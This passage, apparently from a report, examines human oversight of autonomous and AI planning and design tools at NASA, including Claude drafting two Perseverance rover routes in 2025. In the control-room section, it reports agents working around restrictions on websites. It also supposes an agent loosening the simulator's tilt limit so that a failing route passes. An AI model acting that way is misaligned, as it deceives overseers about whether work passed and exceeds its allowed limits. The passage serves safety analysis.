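Nayak and colleagues regard the managers' quick approval of Remote Agent as evidence of their confidence in it. But the managers knew that a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's fault protection, would disable it. Its developers write that this tight control was important in persuading the project team that people could easily retake control of the spacecraft. The managers could therefore accept the program without much confidence in its decisions.

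### When to take control back

Perseverance's team could not easily return to fixed start times, because the planner had changed how people prepared each day and plans would have to be written in a different form. Waldram warns that keeping both methods in regular use would require extra procedures and training and raise the risk of command errors. In August 2023, before adopting the planner, the team held a tabletop exercise on switching in both directions.

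Hazelrig and colleagues include the criteria for abandoning the new method.

| Trouble | What the team would do |
|---|---|
| A very long first shift | Accept up to 10 hours if the causes look like one-off problems of the transition |
| Shifts that stay long | Reassess if several single-sol plans in a row take 8 to 8.5 hours; for plans covering several sols, treat 9 hours or more as long |
| Doubts before a three-sol plan on a Friday | Decide by Thursday whether to go ahead with the planner |
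| Too many workarounds | Multiply each one's complexity by how long it will last, then add up the "pain" for each role and each shift |
| A gap in the simulator's checks on commands | Consider going back |
| Odd thermal behaviour on the rover | Probably go back |

Most of these criteria concern the strain on people. Adding up workarounds by role would show, for instance, that one engineer was dealing with five nuisances that each seemed tolerable alone. The criteria set no limit on how many observations the planner could miss or how often scientists could object to its choices.

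The team was much less patient with heating errors than with long shifts, because a heating error could damage the rover rather than just tire people. It would probably go back if "thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly". This criterion was hard to apply because the hidden workarounds could make normal heating look odd. The planner expert who sat with each shift in the early months was probably best placed to tell harmless oddities from dangerous ones.

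When the planner came into use, Hazelrig and colleagues gave it the mission's highest rating for open risk. By March 2025 they rated it the same as the old method. The mission still reverts to fixed times for safe mode, flight software updates and the weeks when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars, probably because operators want to know exactly when commands will run during those periods.

Operators can also take back some control while the planner runs the rest of the sol. For example, turning the heater on the rover's sample-handling arm on or off puts a mechanical load on the arm, which could disturb its force measurements or damage hardware. Operators therefore have to force the rover to stay awake through several activities, which Waldram calls "unnatural" for the planner.

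### Reconstructing what the spacecraft did

Under the old method, the plan was also a good record of the sol, because activities ran at the planned times. Now their order and timing may be quite different from the plan, so operators have to find out what the rover did before they can plan the next sol. They need to know how much charge is left, which parts are warm and where the arm is.

Operators also need to know why the software made each decision. Castano and colleagues argue that an explanation must connect each decision to what the operators wanted, the condition of the spacecraft and what its software had detected around it. If a picture is missing, the planner may have dropped it as intended because the drive ran late, or a faulty sensor may have reported that the camera was too cold. The next plan should be different in each case.

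A conventional spacecraft usually has one expected outcome, but an autonomous one may have many acceptable ones, so comparing the result with a forecast is not enough to tell whether something went wrong. The Deep Space 1 team discovered the deadlock because they knew when the engine should have stopped. If the program had been free to keep the engine running for several more hours, they would have taken longer to suspect a problem. Long distances and slow data links, which are among the main reasons for using autonomy, also limit how much the spacecraft can send back about its decisions.

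Operators also have to look for faults that the software hides by compensating for them. If one of a rover's heaters weakened slightly every week and the planner started each drive a few minutes later, operators would notice the problem only by comparing current warm-up times with earlier ones.

Perseverance sends back snapshots of its whole schedule, including the state of every activity. Connell and colleagues describe a program, AutoRML, that puts the actual times into a copy of the operators' plan, so people can use their usual planning tool to see what happened. The program also provides the starting point for the next simulation.

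Engineers can recover the reasons for a decision by rerunning the rover's scheduling code on Earth from the conditions recorded on Mars. According to Reich and Chien, this gives them a full trace of the scheduler's steps without the rover having to send it. The method is more trustworthy than a written explanation because the code that made the decision works through the same case again. But it can't show whether the recorded conditions were accurate, so if a faulty temperature reading caused a wrong decision, the rerun would reproduce it.

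### Debugging the software, arguing with people

When these teams disagree with planning software, most of what they do is closer to debugging a tool than to settling a dispute with a colleague. Either colleague in a dispute can give way, but the software cannot reconsider a plan after a geologist explains what a picture is for. Instead, operators change the constraints during a shift, and engineers may change the code later. Crosscheck's search is also a standard debugging method, in which a programmer cuts down the input to find the part that causes the failure.

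The remaining disagreements are between people. MAPGEN's operators had to defend its plans to scientists and engineers, so they avoided plans they could not explain. A geologist can see from Crosscheck's list of energy users that the drive has displaced an observation, and can then raise this with the rover planners. One unhappy member of the Spirit and Opportunity team could hold up a plan, so an omission that nobody could explain would have been especially hard to resolve there.

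Software would come closer to taking part if it could answer the trade-off questions that MAPGEN's users asked. In the battery example, starting the observation at 13:00 would leave the charge one point too low. If the drive's energy use fell in proportion to its length, ending the drive six minutes early would make room for both activities. A program that suggested this would be making a counter-offer, as the camera operator did when the panorama was too large.

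Ho and colleagues' assistant already does this in a small way. When a scientist's chosen drilling sites do not fit into the 24 hours, it can suggest replacing one of them. But the researchers designed it not to tell scientists what they should do, so it cannot object to a plan that follows the rules but seems unwise.

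## Routes drafted by generative AI: the Perseverance drives of December 2025

Ho and colleagues kept their language model out of the choice of route because they expected people to trust it more if it had no direct influence on the planner's decisions. Eleven months earlier, engineers at JPL had given a language model that influence by having Anthropic's Claude draft the routes for two of Perseverance's drives on Mars, on 8 and 10 December 2025. Rover planners normally draw these routes by hand.

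Most public information about the drives comes from NASA and JPL, which ran the demonstration, and from Anthropic, which sells the model. Their accounts agree on the outline but differ on details that matter for judging how much the planners delegated.

### From orbital images to drive commands

Rover planners normally lay out a trail of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, using images from orbit and from the rover's own cameras. JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* describes them wearing 3D glasses to help map the rover's course. AutoNav, the onboard software that steers between waypoints, can only assess terrain a short distance ahead, so planners have to choose a route that keeps the rover out of places where it would have no good options. As an example of the risk, Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* cites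 the Spirit rover, which drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

For the December drives, JPL's engineers set up a process in Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets the model work with files and write code. They gave the model data and lessons from years of driving the rover, which it needed to place waypoints effectively.

According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude also received images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a Mars orbiter, and slope data from digital elevation models. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic says Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints.

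A 200-metre route would contain about 20 such segments. Suppose the seventh crossed the edge of a boulder field. Moving the point where it meets the eighth would change both segments, and the eighth might then cross a steeper slope. Several rounds of checking and revision are therefore more likely to produce a sound route than a single attempt.

Claude also wrote the drive commands, in a format called Rover Markup Language that dates from the Spirit and Opportunity mission. The engineers ran these commands through the simulation they use every day, which covered more than 500,000 variables. JPL describes this as a check that the commands would work with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic says it checked the rover's projected positions and looked for hazards. It may have done both. Many of the variables would rise and fall together, so checking them is not equivalent to running 500,000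 independent tests. The simulation also includes only the hazards in its terrain model, so if the model lacks a patch of soft sand, the simulated rover will cross that ground without trouble.

Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* reports that JPL tested the waypoints on its full-size engineering rover. JPL's release mentions only a "virtual replica", so Universe Today may have confused Perseverance's virtual twin with its physical one.

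The team reviewed and adjusted the route, then sent it to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours.

### The edit in the narrow corridor

Anthropic says the engineers needed to make only minor changes, and describes one. The route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the view from orbit. The rover planners chose to "split the route more precisely" there than Claude had. Anthropic does not explain what "split" means, but the planners probably divided that part of the path into shorter pieces to keep the rover closer to the middle of the corridor.

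Small changes can matter in such a place. In the sharpest HiRISE images, one pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so the edge of a ripple field can be hard to locate. The rover's estimate of its position also drifts as it drives. A chart reproduced by Universe Today shows the uncertainty growing from zero to almost 33 metres over a 655-metre drive. If it grew steadily, it would have reached about 5 metres after the first 100 metres, which could be wider than a narrow corridor. AutoNav might not have corrected for a badly placed waypoint, because it assesses the ground mainly by its shape, and loose sand can be as smooth as firm soil.

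Claude could review its own draft and correct a segment that crossed a hazard it had already identified, but the review used the same orbital images, so it could not find hazards those images did not show. The simulation might have missed the same hazards, depending on which images the engineers had used for its terrain. This is a practical example of the theoretical limit on programs that lack information a person has. The models on sale a year later are much more capable and might read the orbital images better, but they still could not use images they had not been given.

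JPL's release says the AI used "the same imagery and data that human planners rely on". This conflicts with Anthropic's account, because the planners relied on ground images that Claude did not have. JPL's sentence is accurate only if it refers to the orbital images and slope data, which planners also use, especially for parts of a route the rover can't yet see.

Giving the model the rover's images as well seems an obvious remedy, and other researchers are working on software that reads them. In *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026), researchers marked where Perseverance's wheels later went on pictures from its navigation cameras, then trained a model to connect the look of the ground with how the rover and its suspension responded. In *OWLS*, Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, a written description of ground that a rover can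 cross. The model scored every pixel of a camera image against the description, and a planner used the scores to decide where the rover could go quickly.

Both methods address the kind of judgement the planners made about the ripples, but neither has yet replaced it on Mars. The first team ran its hardware test on Earth, mostly on flat ground with large rocks as obstacles. Ku and colleagues tested their method on a rover on Earth, 200 simulated terrains and real planetary images. A rover's cameras cannot see the far end of a long route, so planners and software still depend on orbital images for that part.

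### What the planners delegated

JPL said in its release that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". But according to the caption of NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*, a map of the second drive, the rover's drivers determined a short stretch at the start using the rover's images of the ground ahead, which contradicts a literal reading of JPL's statement. Anthropic does not say on which day the drivers changed the route through the corridor. If it was the second day, the corridor might have been part of this opening stretch. Otherwise, people contributed to the route in at least two places.

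According to the caption, AutoNav could choose paths only inside "keep-in zones" on the map. Rover planners normally draw these zones, but the caption does not specify who drew them for this drive.

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the destination | People, as on other drives |
| Supplying data and driving experience | JPL's engineers |
| Interpreting the orbital images and slope data | Claude |
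| Setting the first stretch on 10 December | Rover planners |
| Drafting the rest of the waypoints and writing commands | Claude |
| Running the simulation and reviewing the route | JPL's engineers |
| Adjusting the path through the corridor | Rover planners |
| Sending the commands | The operations team |
| Steering between waypoints | AutoNav, inside the keep-in zones |

JPL therefore had Claude write the first draft of most of the route and the commands for it, but kept the decision to use the draft. Claude had no part in steering. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) incorrectly reported that a vision-language model had "planned and executed entirely" the route.

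JPL's wording was more modest when it opened its Rover Operations Center on 10 December, the day of the second drive. According to Mars Daily's *NASA JPL Unveils Rover Operations Center for Moon, Mars Missions* (2025), which carries JPL's text, the team showed guests from the space and AI industries how generative AI "can assist rover planners". This wording describes the division of work better. JPL's claims still call for some caution, because JPL set up the center partly to attract commercial partners.

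### From drawing routes to reviewing them

A planner who draws a route has to look at each stretch of ground to place the next waypoint. When AI drafts the route, the planner instead has to decide beforehand what information to give the model and afterward find what is wrong with the result.

The first job is harder than handing over old plans. Experienced planners may avoid a certain texture of sand without having written down why. If they leave this out, the model may produce a route that follows every stated rule and still makes them uneasy. Each correction lets them add the missing rule, but it can also reveal missing data. After the corridor edit, for example, if a team only told the model to keep further from ripples, it would still have to locate them from orbital data.

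The reviewer has to notice what the draft omits as well as its errors. A smooth line between two ripple fields can look reasonable until someone opens the ground images. In the drone experiment, people left the most errors uncorrected when the software had already filed its answer, and a finished route might have a similar effect on a hurried planner. As a precaution, the reviewer could study the ground images and mark doubtful places before seeing the AI's route. This would use up some of the time saved, but it would give the reviewer an independent opinion to compare with the draft.

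The model could also help by marking where its evidence is weak. In *AI at Work* (Shelton), Lukas Mandrake, who manages a data science programme at JPL, says that the lab's systems must be able to indicate when they should not be trusted. Anthropic's account mentions no warning from Claude about the corridor. A note that the orbital images left the edges of the ripples unclear would have shown reviewers where to check, though a model can flag only the uncertainty it detects.

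After a drive, planners already use a reconstruction to work out why AutoNav chose one path over the others. In JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, black lines fan out ahead of the rover to show the paths the software was evaluating. No comparable picture of the routes Claude rejected has appeared. With one, reviewers could easily check whether a wider gap had been available.

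Anthropic expects the new method to reduce the time operators spend on training as well as on planning. Less training could leave the mission with less of the skill it needs to review routes. The planners who corrected the corridor had learned to judge sand by drawing routes and seeing what happened to them. If new staff mainly approve drafts, they will have fewer chances to learn this. Perseverance's robotics team has already lost more than half its members, which makes it tempting to cut training. Having trainees draw some routes by hand and compare them with the AI's would preserve this practice and produce useful data.

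In this case, Claude resembled a junior colleague drafting a document more than a scheduler. It interpreted evidence, drafted a route in the planners' own format and revised it. But Anthropic describes no exchange in which the planners explained their objection and Claude defended or withdrew its choice. The planners changed the route themselves, as they would change a tool's output.

### What two drives can establish

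The two drives show that a language model can draft a usable route on Mars when people prepare its inputs and check its work. They don't show how often it would succeed, or whether its drafts are as good as a human planner's. Even a method that fails one time in five would succeed twice in a row 64 percent of the time.

Claude's share of the success is also hard to determine. AutoNav has evaluated the terrain for more than 90 percent of the distance Perseverance has driven, and it can compensate for a mediocre route by steering around rocks. The planners also improved the route before the rover drove it. The difference between the planned and actual paths on NASA's map is a poor measure of the plan's quality, because the rover might depart from a good plan to avoid a small rock, or closely follow a plan through sand that happened to hold its weight. The distances were not exceptional either,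 since the rover had driven much further in a single sol the previous June.

The number and kind of human edits would be better evidence. Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, calls the edits minor but does not say how many there were or how far the planners moved the path.

The claims come without a published comparison with human planners. When Ho and colleagues mentioned the drives in November 2026, they cited JPL's press release. *AI for Science* (Mercer, 2026), a set of slides from a NASA chief technologist, shows the 8 December route on one slide beside two examples of the rover avoiding hazards by itself. The only technical paper on that slide is about AutoNav and appeared two weeks before the first AI-planned drive.

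JPL has what it needs to properly compare Claude's routes with those of human planners. Engineers could give Claude and a human planner the same images for 50 past drives, then ask other planners to review the routes without knowing who drew them. They could count the corrections, time the whole process and run both routes in simulation. If they gave Claude the ground images for only half of the drives, they would also learn how much those images matter. To test the reviewers, they could plant a plausible error in some drafts, such as a waypoint too close to a ripple field.

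Ho and colleagues offer another useful example, although their rover was only simulated. They ran their planner's route 200 times with varying speeds, and 99.5 percent of the runs finished within the time limit. Neither JPL nor Anthropic has published such an estimate for the December routes, so readers can't tell how wide their safety margin was.

JPL's engineers estimate that Claude would halve planning time, according to Anthropic. It isn't clear whether the estimate includes the time spent preparing the context and reviewing the draft. Much of the preparation needs doing only once, so the time it adds per drive would be much smaller over 200 drives than over two. Reviewing takes time on every drive, and a careful review of a difficult route might take nearly as long as drawing it.

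Anthropic also suggests that quicker planning will let operators fit in more drives, but on an ordinary sol it probably won't, because the team has at most one uplink and other people are preparing the rest of the plan at the same time. If drawing a route took one hour instead of two, but another task still lasted until the end of the shift, the rover would get its commands no sooner. The benefit could be greater before a weekend. JPL roboticist Vandi Verma has explained that planning three sols of driving at once means creating and evaluating three times as many path segments in a day. Planners also can't know exactly where each drive will end and the next will begin. A program that quickly drafted routes from several possible stopping points might make multi-sol drives practical more often, if planners had time to review all the routes.

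### After the demonstration

The December drives led to no publicly documented routine use in the following ten months. In August, Brown (2026), in *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars*, still counted two demonstrations. The same month, Loupia (2026), in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, wrote that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes, which may refer only to the December drives. When Perseverance broke the off-world distance record in October, JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) described AutoNav as plotting a course between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth". The two AI-planned drives made up about 1 percent of the 45.22 kilometres the rover had driven by then. JPL could have run further trials without announcing them, but people evidently still planned the routes in most cases.

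Politics may have interfered with JPL's use of Anthropic's Claude. On 27 February 2026, the US government ordered all its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Axios listed JPL's Mars drive among the affected uses (*These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026). NASA told FedScoop that it had stopped using Anthropic's products or planned to. A judge later barred the administration from enforcing measures meant to cut the company off from the federal government (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). In September, an appeals court upheld a separate ban on military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

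None of these reports shows that the order stopped further AI-planned drives. JPL may have wanted more testing or had more urgent work. But the episode shows that a mission that depends on a commercial model could lose access within days for reasons unrelated to the model's performance. It would then need human planners who can still draw a route. The Onboard Planner does not carry this risk, because NASA controls the software and can keep running it for as long as the rover lasts.

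### Language models around the control room

Other documented uses keep language models at some distance from live commands. TechTarget reports that NASA's Artemis programme uses generative AI to search thousands of technical documents, requirements, simulations and telemetry streams, and is developing tools for risk management and engineering compliance. An engineer can check a requirement that such a tool finds against the original document, which is much easier than checking a route over ground nobody has visited.

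A proposal from the University of California, Davis, is closer to the flight controllers' own work. Whittle and co-authors describe RASAGE, a proof-of-concept assistant for planning spacewalks without help from Earth. Their wider design combines a language model trained on spacewalk material with a searchable knowledge base, physical simulations and software that coordinates the steps. After examining which mission control roles could move on board, they concluded that software could take over procedural and analytical functions, while people should oversee tasks that depend on experience or strategy. Route planning is harder to divide this way, because the corridor edit was a small analytical correction that depended on experience.

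Ho and colleagues' results give some idea of how reliably such assistants run other programs. With all its tools, GPT-5.4 made every expected tool call with the right settings for 46.8 percent of the questions, and did so in all four attempts for only 41.9 percent. The measure is strict, because an assistant can sometimes reach a correct answer by another path. But if it reruns a planner with the wrong start time, it may faithfully explain the wrong route.

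Raymond Francis, a science operations engineer at JPL, told Shelton that large language models need more computing power than a spacecraft can carry. For now, this helps keep people in the process, because a route that Claude drafts on Earth has to go through the planners before it is sent to Mars. But JPL's managers already imagine intelligent systems on board future rovers and drones, which could draft a route and follow it before anyone on Earth had seen it.

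The behavior of AI agents elsewhere in 2026 is a reason to be careful about removing that step. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Those tasks were very different from drafting a rover's route, and neither JPL nor Anthropic reports anything similar in the December drives. Still, a written instruction may not be enough to keep an agent within its limits. If a route-drafting agent could change the simulator's settings and its draft kept failing the tilt check, it might raise the permitted tilt instead of finding flatter ground, and the planners would receive a route marked as having passed. Engineers can prevent this by denying the agent permission to alter the simulator, the flight rules or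 the keep-in zones, and by leaving the uplink to people.

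## Hardware and mission designs proposed by AI

Rover planners know what a good route looks like. Engineers have more time than rover planners to check what the software produces, but a hardware design may look very different from anything they would have drawn. Much of their influence comes before the software runs, when they decide what the hardware has to do.

### An evolved antenna in orbit

NASA first flew AI-designed hardware in 2006 on Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites. Their antennas needed both a wide beam and a wide frequency range, which are hard to achieve together. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) describes designing them with evolutionary algorithms, which score many candidate designs, then create new ones by varying and combining the best. Engineers wrote the scoring rule, or fitness function, and used their experience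 of wire antennas to choose the general type to search.

The team ran two algorithms, only one of which could give the antenna branching arms, and built the best design from each. Both antennas performed about as well as one that the mission's contractor had designed by hand.

During flight-qualification testing, the mission's requirements changed. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team obtained new designs with minimal changes to the algorithms, mostly to the fitness functions, which score candidate designs. The search could restart quickly, but people first had to translate the new requirements into those functions, or the algorithms would have kept improving an antenna for the old requirements.

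### How Goddard engineers specify a part

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center uses a related method to design brackets, mounts and other load-bearing parts. Ryan McClelland, a research engineer there, developed the process around commercial design software and calls the results "evolved structures". The software simulates the stresses in a volume of material, removes material that carries little load, and repeats.

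According to McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications*, the engineer first lists the requirements and records the source of each. They then draw the volumes that the part must include, such as the metal around each bolt hole, and the volumes it must avoid, such as the path of light through a telescope. They also enter the launch loads, the material and the manufacturing method. Usually they set a target mass and ask the software for the stiffest part of that mass. The software can return several designs in an hour or two.

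The software follows the engineer's inputs literally. If the engineer doesn't mark a bolt hole as forbidden, the software will probably fill it with metal. If one mount holds a 10-kilogram component and another holds half a kilogram, the software may leave the second mount unconnected to the rest of the part. A human designer would know to keep the hole open and connect both mounts without being told.

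The results can also improve the specification. When nobody has decided where the bolts should go, an engineer can let the software anchor the part anywhere on a large surface. The software generates thick struts where bolts would be most useful, and the engineer puts bolts there and runs the design again. A colleague might have suggested the same positions unprompted, whereas an engineer using the software has to think of running this test and infer the positions from the shape.

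### Checking a shape nobody would have drawn

The parts look like bones. McClelland told NASA that they seem "somewhat alien and weird" until people see them in use. He also said that "the algorithms do need a human eye", because they sometimes make a structure too thin.

Engineers smooth out lumps left by the coarse calculation, delete stray surfaces and add spare holes for cables or thermal blankets. They then analyse the edited part with finite element software, which divides it into small pieces and calculates the stress in each. The designer can do this alone for a prototype, but specialists do a more extensive analysis that includes vibration for a part that will fly. The person who will prepare the part for manufacture comments on the design before it is final. Inspectors check the position and size of every strut, mainly to catch gross errors such as a part made from the wrong file.

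Engineers can measure the load at which a strut breaks without understanding why it curves. An odd shape is therefore easier to accept than an odd diagnosis, which a crew may have to act on at once. But the stress analysis still requires judgement. In one example from McClelland's guide, the modelled stress is 232.5 megapascals beside a bolt and 83 megapascals one element away. The guide uses the lower figure because the model unrealistically treats the bolted joint as perfectly rigid. An engineer who discounted high stresses beside bolts without understanding the reason might dismiss a real weak spot.

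The quick analysis also copies its loads from the design study. If the engineer forgot a load, both will omit it and the part will pass. The specialists' separate analysis and physical tests give the team a better chance of noticing the omission.

*Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022) compared the software with two expert engineers in designing a bracket for EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope for studying planets around other stars. The bracket had to fit two sets of bolts, keep clear of the light path and survive the jolt of a parachute opening. It also had to weigh about 0.2 kilograms and have no natural vibration below 100 hertz.

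The engineers spent two days on four versions. The first, two flat plates joined by ribs, was too heavy. They cut pockets in it for the second version and adjusted the pockets for the third. The fourth was radically different and met the requirements, but no workshop could readily make it. With the software, one engineer spent half an hour entering requirements and the computer took about an hour.

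McClelland compares the designs by dividing each design's lowest vibration frequency by its mass. The third human version reached 240 hertz per kilogram, compared with 740 for the software's design for milling and 885 for its design for 3D printing. A design that met both targets would score at least 500, so the third human version must have missed at least one.

This is strong evidence for the software on this bracket, but the test covered only one bracket and two engineers, and McClelland was testing his own process. The engineers also worked without an optimiser, drawing a shape by hand and checking it, so the test compared tools as much as designers.

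Physical tests support the designs. Three brackets vibrated within 3 percent of the predicted frequency. Those tested to failure generally held far more than predicted, but the milled bracket was stronger than the printed ones, the reverse of what the analysis had predicted. Engineers could use these results to calibrate their trust before a flight, relying more on the software's stiffness figures than on its ranking of strengths. McClelland had tried the process on 20 other applications by 2022, and Holmes's *Text-to-spaceship* puts the total at more than 60. *Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) reports that by 2024 NASA planned to use such parts on Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan, and on Mars Sample Return.

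### From a bracket to a spacecraft

Goddard engineers can now skip much of the drawing. According to Holmes, an engineer discusses a part with an AI by voice or text, and the AI writes the input file for the optimiser. The system then produces a 3D model and a stress report. create's *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength* adds that NASA uses generative AI to break scientific needs down into engineering requirements.

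Reim, in *NASA Tests AI's Ability To Engineer A Spaceship*, reports that the small NASA team is testing whether groups of AI agents can develop a spacecraft from a couple of sentences. McClelland (2026) wrote in the abstract of *Text-to-Spaceship*, a June 2026 talk, that the work had already gone from balloon brackets to full payload designs.

As AI takes over the specification, keeping the check independent of the design becomes harder. Suppose an engineer says that the largest load is vertical, and the AI enters it along the wrong axis. The part and the stress report would agree, and both would be wrong. A person could catch this in minutes by reading the input file or working out the loads separately, but not by reading only the report.

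### Daphne as a design peer

People disagree more about what makes a good choice of instruments and orbits for a mission than about what makes a good bracket. Selva's group built Daphne to help with this choice, and engineers use it to plan groups of Earth-observing satellites. The group later adapted it to diagnose faults for crews.

With five possible instruments and five possible orbits, there are 25 yes-or-no choices about which instrument to put in which orbit, and so 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible designs. Daphne estimates each design's cost and its scientific benefit, which depends on how many measurement requirements the design meets. Engineers look for the designs on the Pareto front, which are those whose scientific benefit can't be increased without also increasing their cost.

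Viros i Martin and Selva wanted Daphne to be a "design peer" instead of an assistant that waits for questions. Daphne searches for better designs in the background and notifies the engineer when it finds some. It also comments on a design as the engineer edits it. For example, one of its rules favours afternoon orbits for certain atmospheric chemistry instruments, because the light is good and pollution peaks then. If an engineer asks why a design scored badly, Daphne can trace the score back to particular requirements and assumptions.

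Viros i Martin and Selva had nine JPL engineers design a soil-moisture mission twice, once with the features described in *Daphne* and once with a more traditional design tool. They scored the results from 0 (no improvement on the starting designs) to 1 (matching the best set found by a long automated search). The engineers averaged 0.77 with Daphne's features and 0.32 without them, a statistically significant difference.

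That result is weaker evidence of teamwork because Daphne's own search supplied some of the designs. The experiment had no condition in which Daphne worked alone, so it cannot show how much the engineers added.

Each engineer also took a ten-question test of what they had learned, choosing which of two equal-cost designs had the higher science score. Test results did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but nine people are too few to rule out a modest loss of learning. In interviews, engineers called the automated search a double-edged sword because it found better designs but made it harder to learn how the options were related.

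Daphne's developers followed this up with 26 students, who used one set of features that cast it as a peer and another that cast it as an assistant. They left out eight students for whom the background search had failed. With 15 minutes per task, neither design quality nor learning differed significantly between the two roles. Students who used Daphne more tended to learn more, but this could easily have been chance.

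### AI in stronger and weaker teams

Engineers usually design in teams, and an AI's proposals can disrupt a team that already works well. In a 2021 Carnegie Mellon experiment, described in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues gave a deep-learning AI to teams whose members worked remotely, then abruptly changed the design problem partway through. The AI helped low-performing teams before the change but hurt high-performing teams throughout.

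This may be consistent with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, even though people in that analysis gained most from AI when they were better than it at the task. A team can be better than other teams without being better than the AI. A good team may also lose more when it stops to assess suggestions, because its own work was going well.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Smashing Magazine's *The “Bug-Free” Workforce* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by researchers from Harvard, Columbia and Yeshiva University in which automation lowered teams' performance and trust and caused more coordination failures. Low- and medium-skilled teams suffered most. Automating part of a team's work is different from giving designers advice, so the two studies are hard to combine into a rule about who benefits.

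MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes a spring 2026 contest at MIT in which 31 undergraduates in seven teams had four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine, with almost unlimited use of leading language models. The winning team, 811 Crew, resisted using AI and relied on what its members already knew about engines. Its engine ran and produced thrust. Another team, Fast and Fractured, had no experience with gas turbines and used AI heavily to compare possible designs. Its small test combustor lit on the first attempt, but its full engine stopped when the rotor rubbed against the housing and seized.

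The contest was not a controlled experiment. Teams chose how much to use AI, and they differed in experience, which MIT's staff thought mattered a great deal. The seized rotor may have had nothing to do with the AI's advice. But the organisers could see the students' prompts and met them every week, so their observations are still useful. Students found the models good at filling gaps in their knowledge and suggesting alternatives. Once detailed design began, the models' invented facts, excessive agreement and poor grasp of physics slowed the students down. A teaching assistant also noticed that early failures to get useful answers could quickly lead to under-reliance, as students formed a lasting low opinion of the AI and stopped using it.

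Goddard's software had been designing usable brackets for years, so one winning team member's conclusion that AI "can't do design" is too broad. The software had a precise goal and a simulation to score each attempt, whereas the students were asking language models about an engine whose parts, suppliers and deadlines all affected one another. Aerospace America reported similar caution among students in a radio-controlled aircraft competition, who used language models mostly for research and saw limits to using them in final designs.

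### Whether proposing makes a collaborator

A system that proposes a design does more than a drawing program, but to count as a collaborator it should also be able to defend the design, respond to criticism and sometimes question the goal.

| System | Reasons it can give | What happens after criticism | Who can change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna algorithms | A score | Engineers change the scoring rule and run the search again | Engineers |
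| Goddard's design software | A stress analysis | Engineers edit the shape or change the constraints | Engineers, sometimes prompted by the result |
| Daphne | The requirements and assumptions behind a score | Engineers change the design and Daphne scores it again | Engineers |
| Language models | An argument in words | The model can revise its proposal, but may agree too readily | Either side can suggest a change |

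The first three search for designs that meet a goal people have set. Daphne comes closest to a colleague, because it can criticise an engineer's design as well as offer its own. But people fix its measure of scientific benefit before the work begins. Viros i Martin and Selva note that climate scientists may want accurate soil-moisture readings while weather forecasters may prefer finer detail. Daphne can find an excellent mission for either group, but it cannot propose a compromise between them.

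A language model could suggest a design, which is the main reason to think that newer systems may become collaborators in design. The excessive agreement that MIT's students encountered is a serious obstacle. If a model abandons a sound design as soon as an engineer objects, its agreement doesn't show that the engineer is right. Researchers could test this by giving a model valid and mistaken objections to the same proposals and checking whether it accepts only the valid ones, as a good colleague would.

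Whether a model acts as a tool or a collaborator can also depend on how people choose to use it. *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (2026) found that some pairs of software designers with access to a language model didn't use it, some looked things up with it, and others had it generate ideas or produce the design.

### Fixing on the first proposal

Designers tend to reproduce examples they have seen, which is known as fixation. Harvard Design Magazine's *Fixation by Design* describes an early study in which people fixated on a flawed example even though they knew about the flaws and that they should avoid them. It also cites a 2024 experiment in which people using AI image generators showed more fixation and produced fewer and less varied ideas. A finished-looking picture may be harder to set aside than a rough sketch.

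How the AI takes part seems to affect the quality of people's ideas. In two experiments, *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people produced better ideas when the AI asked them questions or led the process, but not when it offered suggestions or when they used an ordinary chatbot. The paper gives fixation and the difficulty of the task as possible explanations. Since ideas also improved when the AI led, an early proposal from a machine isn't always harmful. These were product ideas, however, and a spacecraft has many more constraints to keep designers from straying from the problem or settling too soon.

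People fixate on particular designs even without AI. The two engineers who designed the EXCITE bracket kept their ribbed plates for three versions before trying something else. After noticing that users searched small areas of the design space, Daphne's developers added a feature that points to neglected areas. Goddard's software can also run several target masses and manufacturing methods side by side. These alternatives give engineers more shapes to choose from, but they all start from the same statement of the problem. An engineer who assumes that an instrument needs a bracket won't learn from more bracket designs that it could bolt directly to the telescope.

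### Keeping the skill to judge

McClelland argues that evolved structures depend less on the designer's experience and skill, and that the software frees engineers to think about what a part has to do. But under his guide, engineers still have to choose a sensible mass, recognise a structure that is too thin and decide which stress figures to believe. Engineers who mainly review finished parts, like rover planners who mainly approve drafted routes, may get too little practice to judge well.

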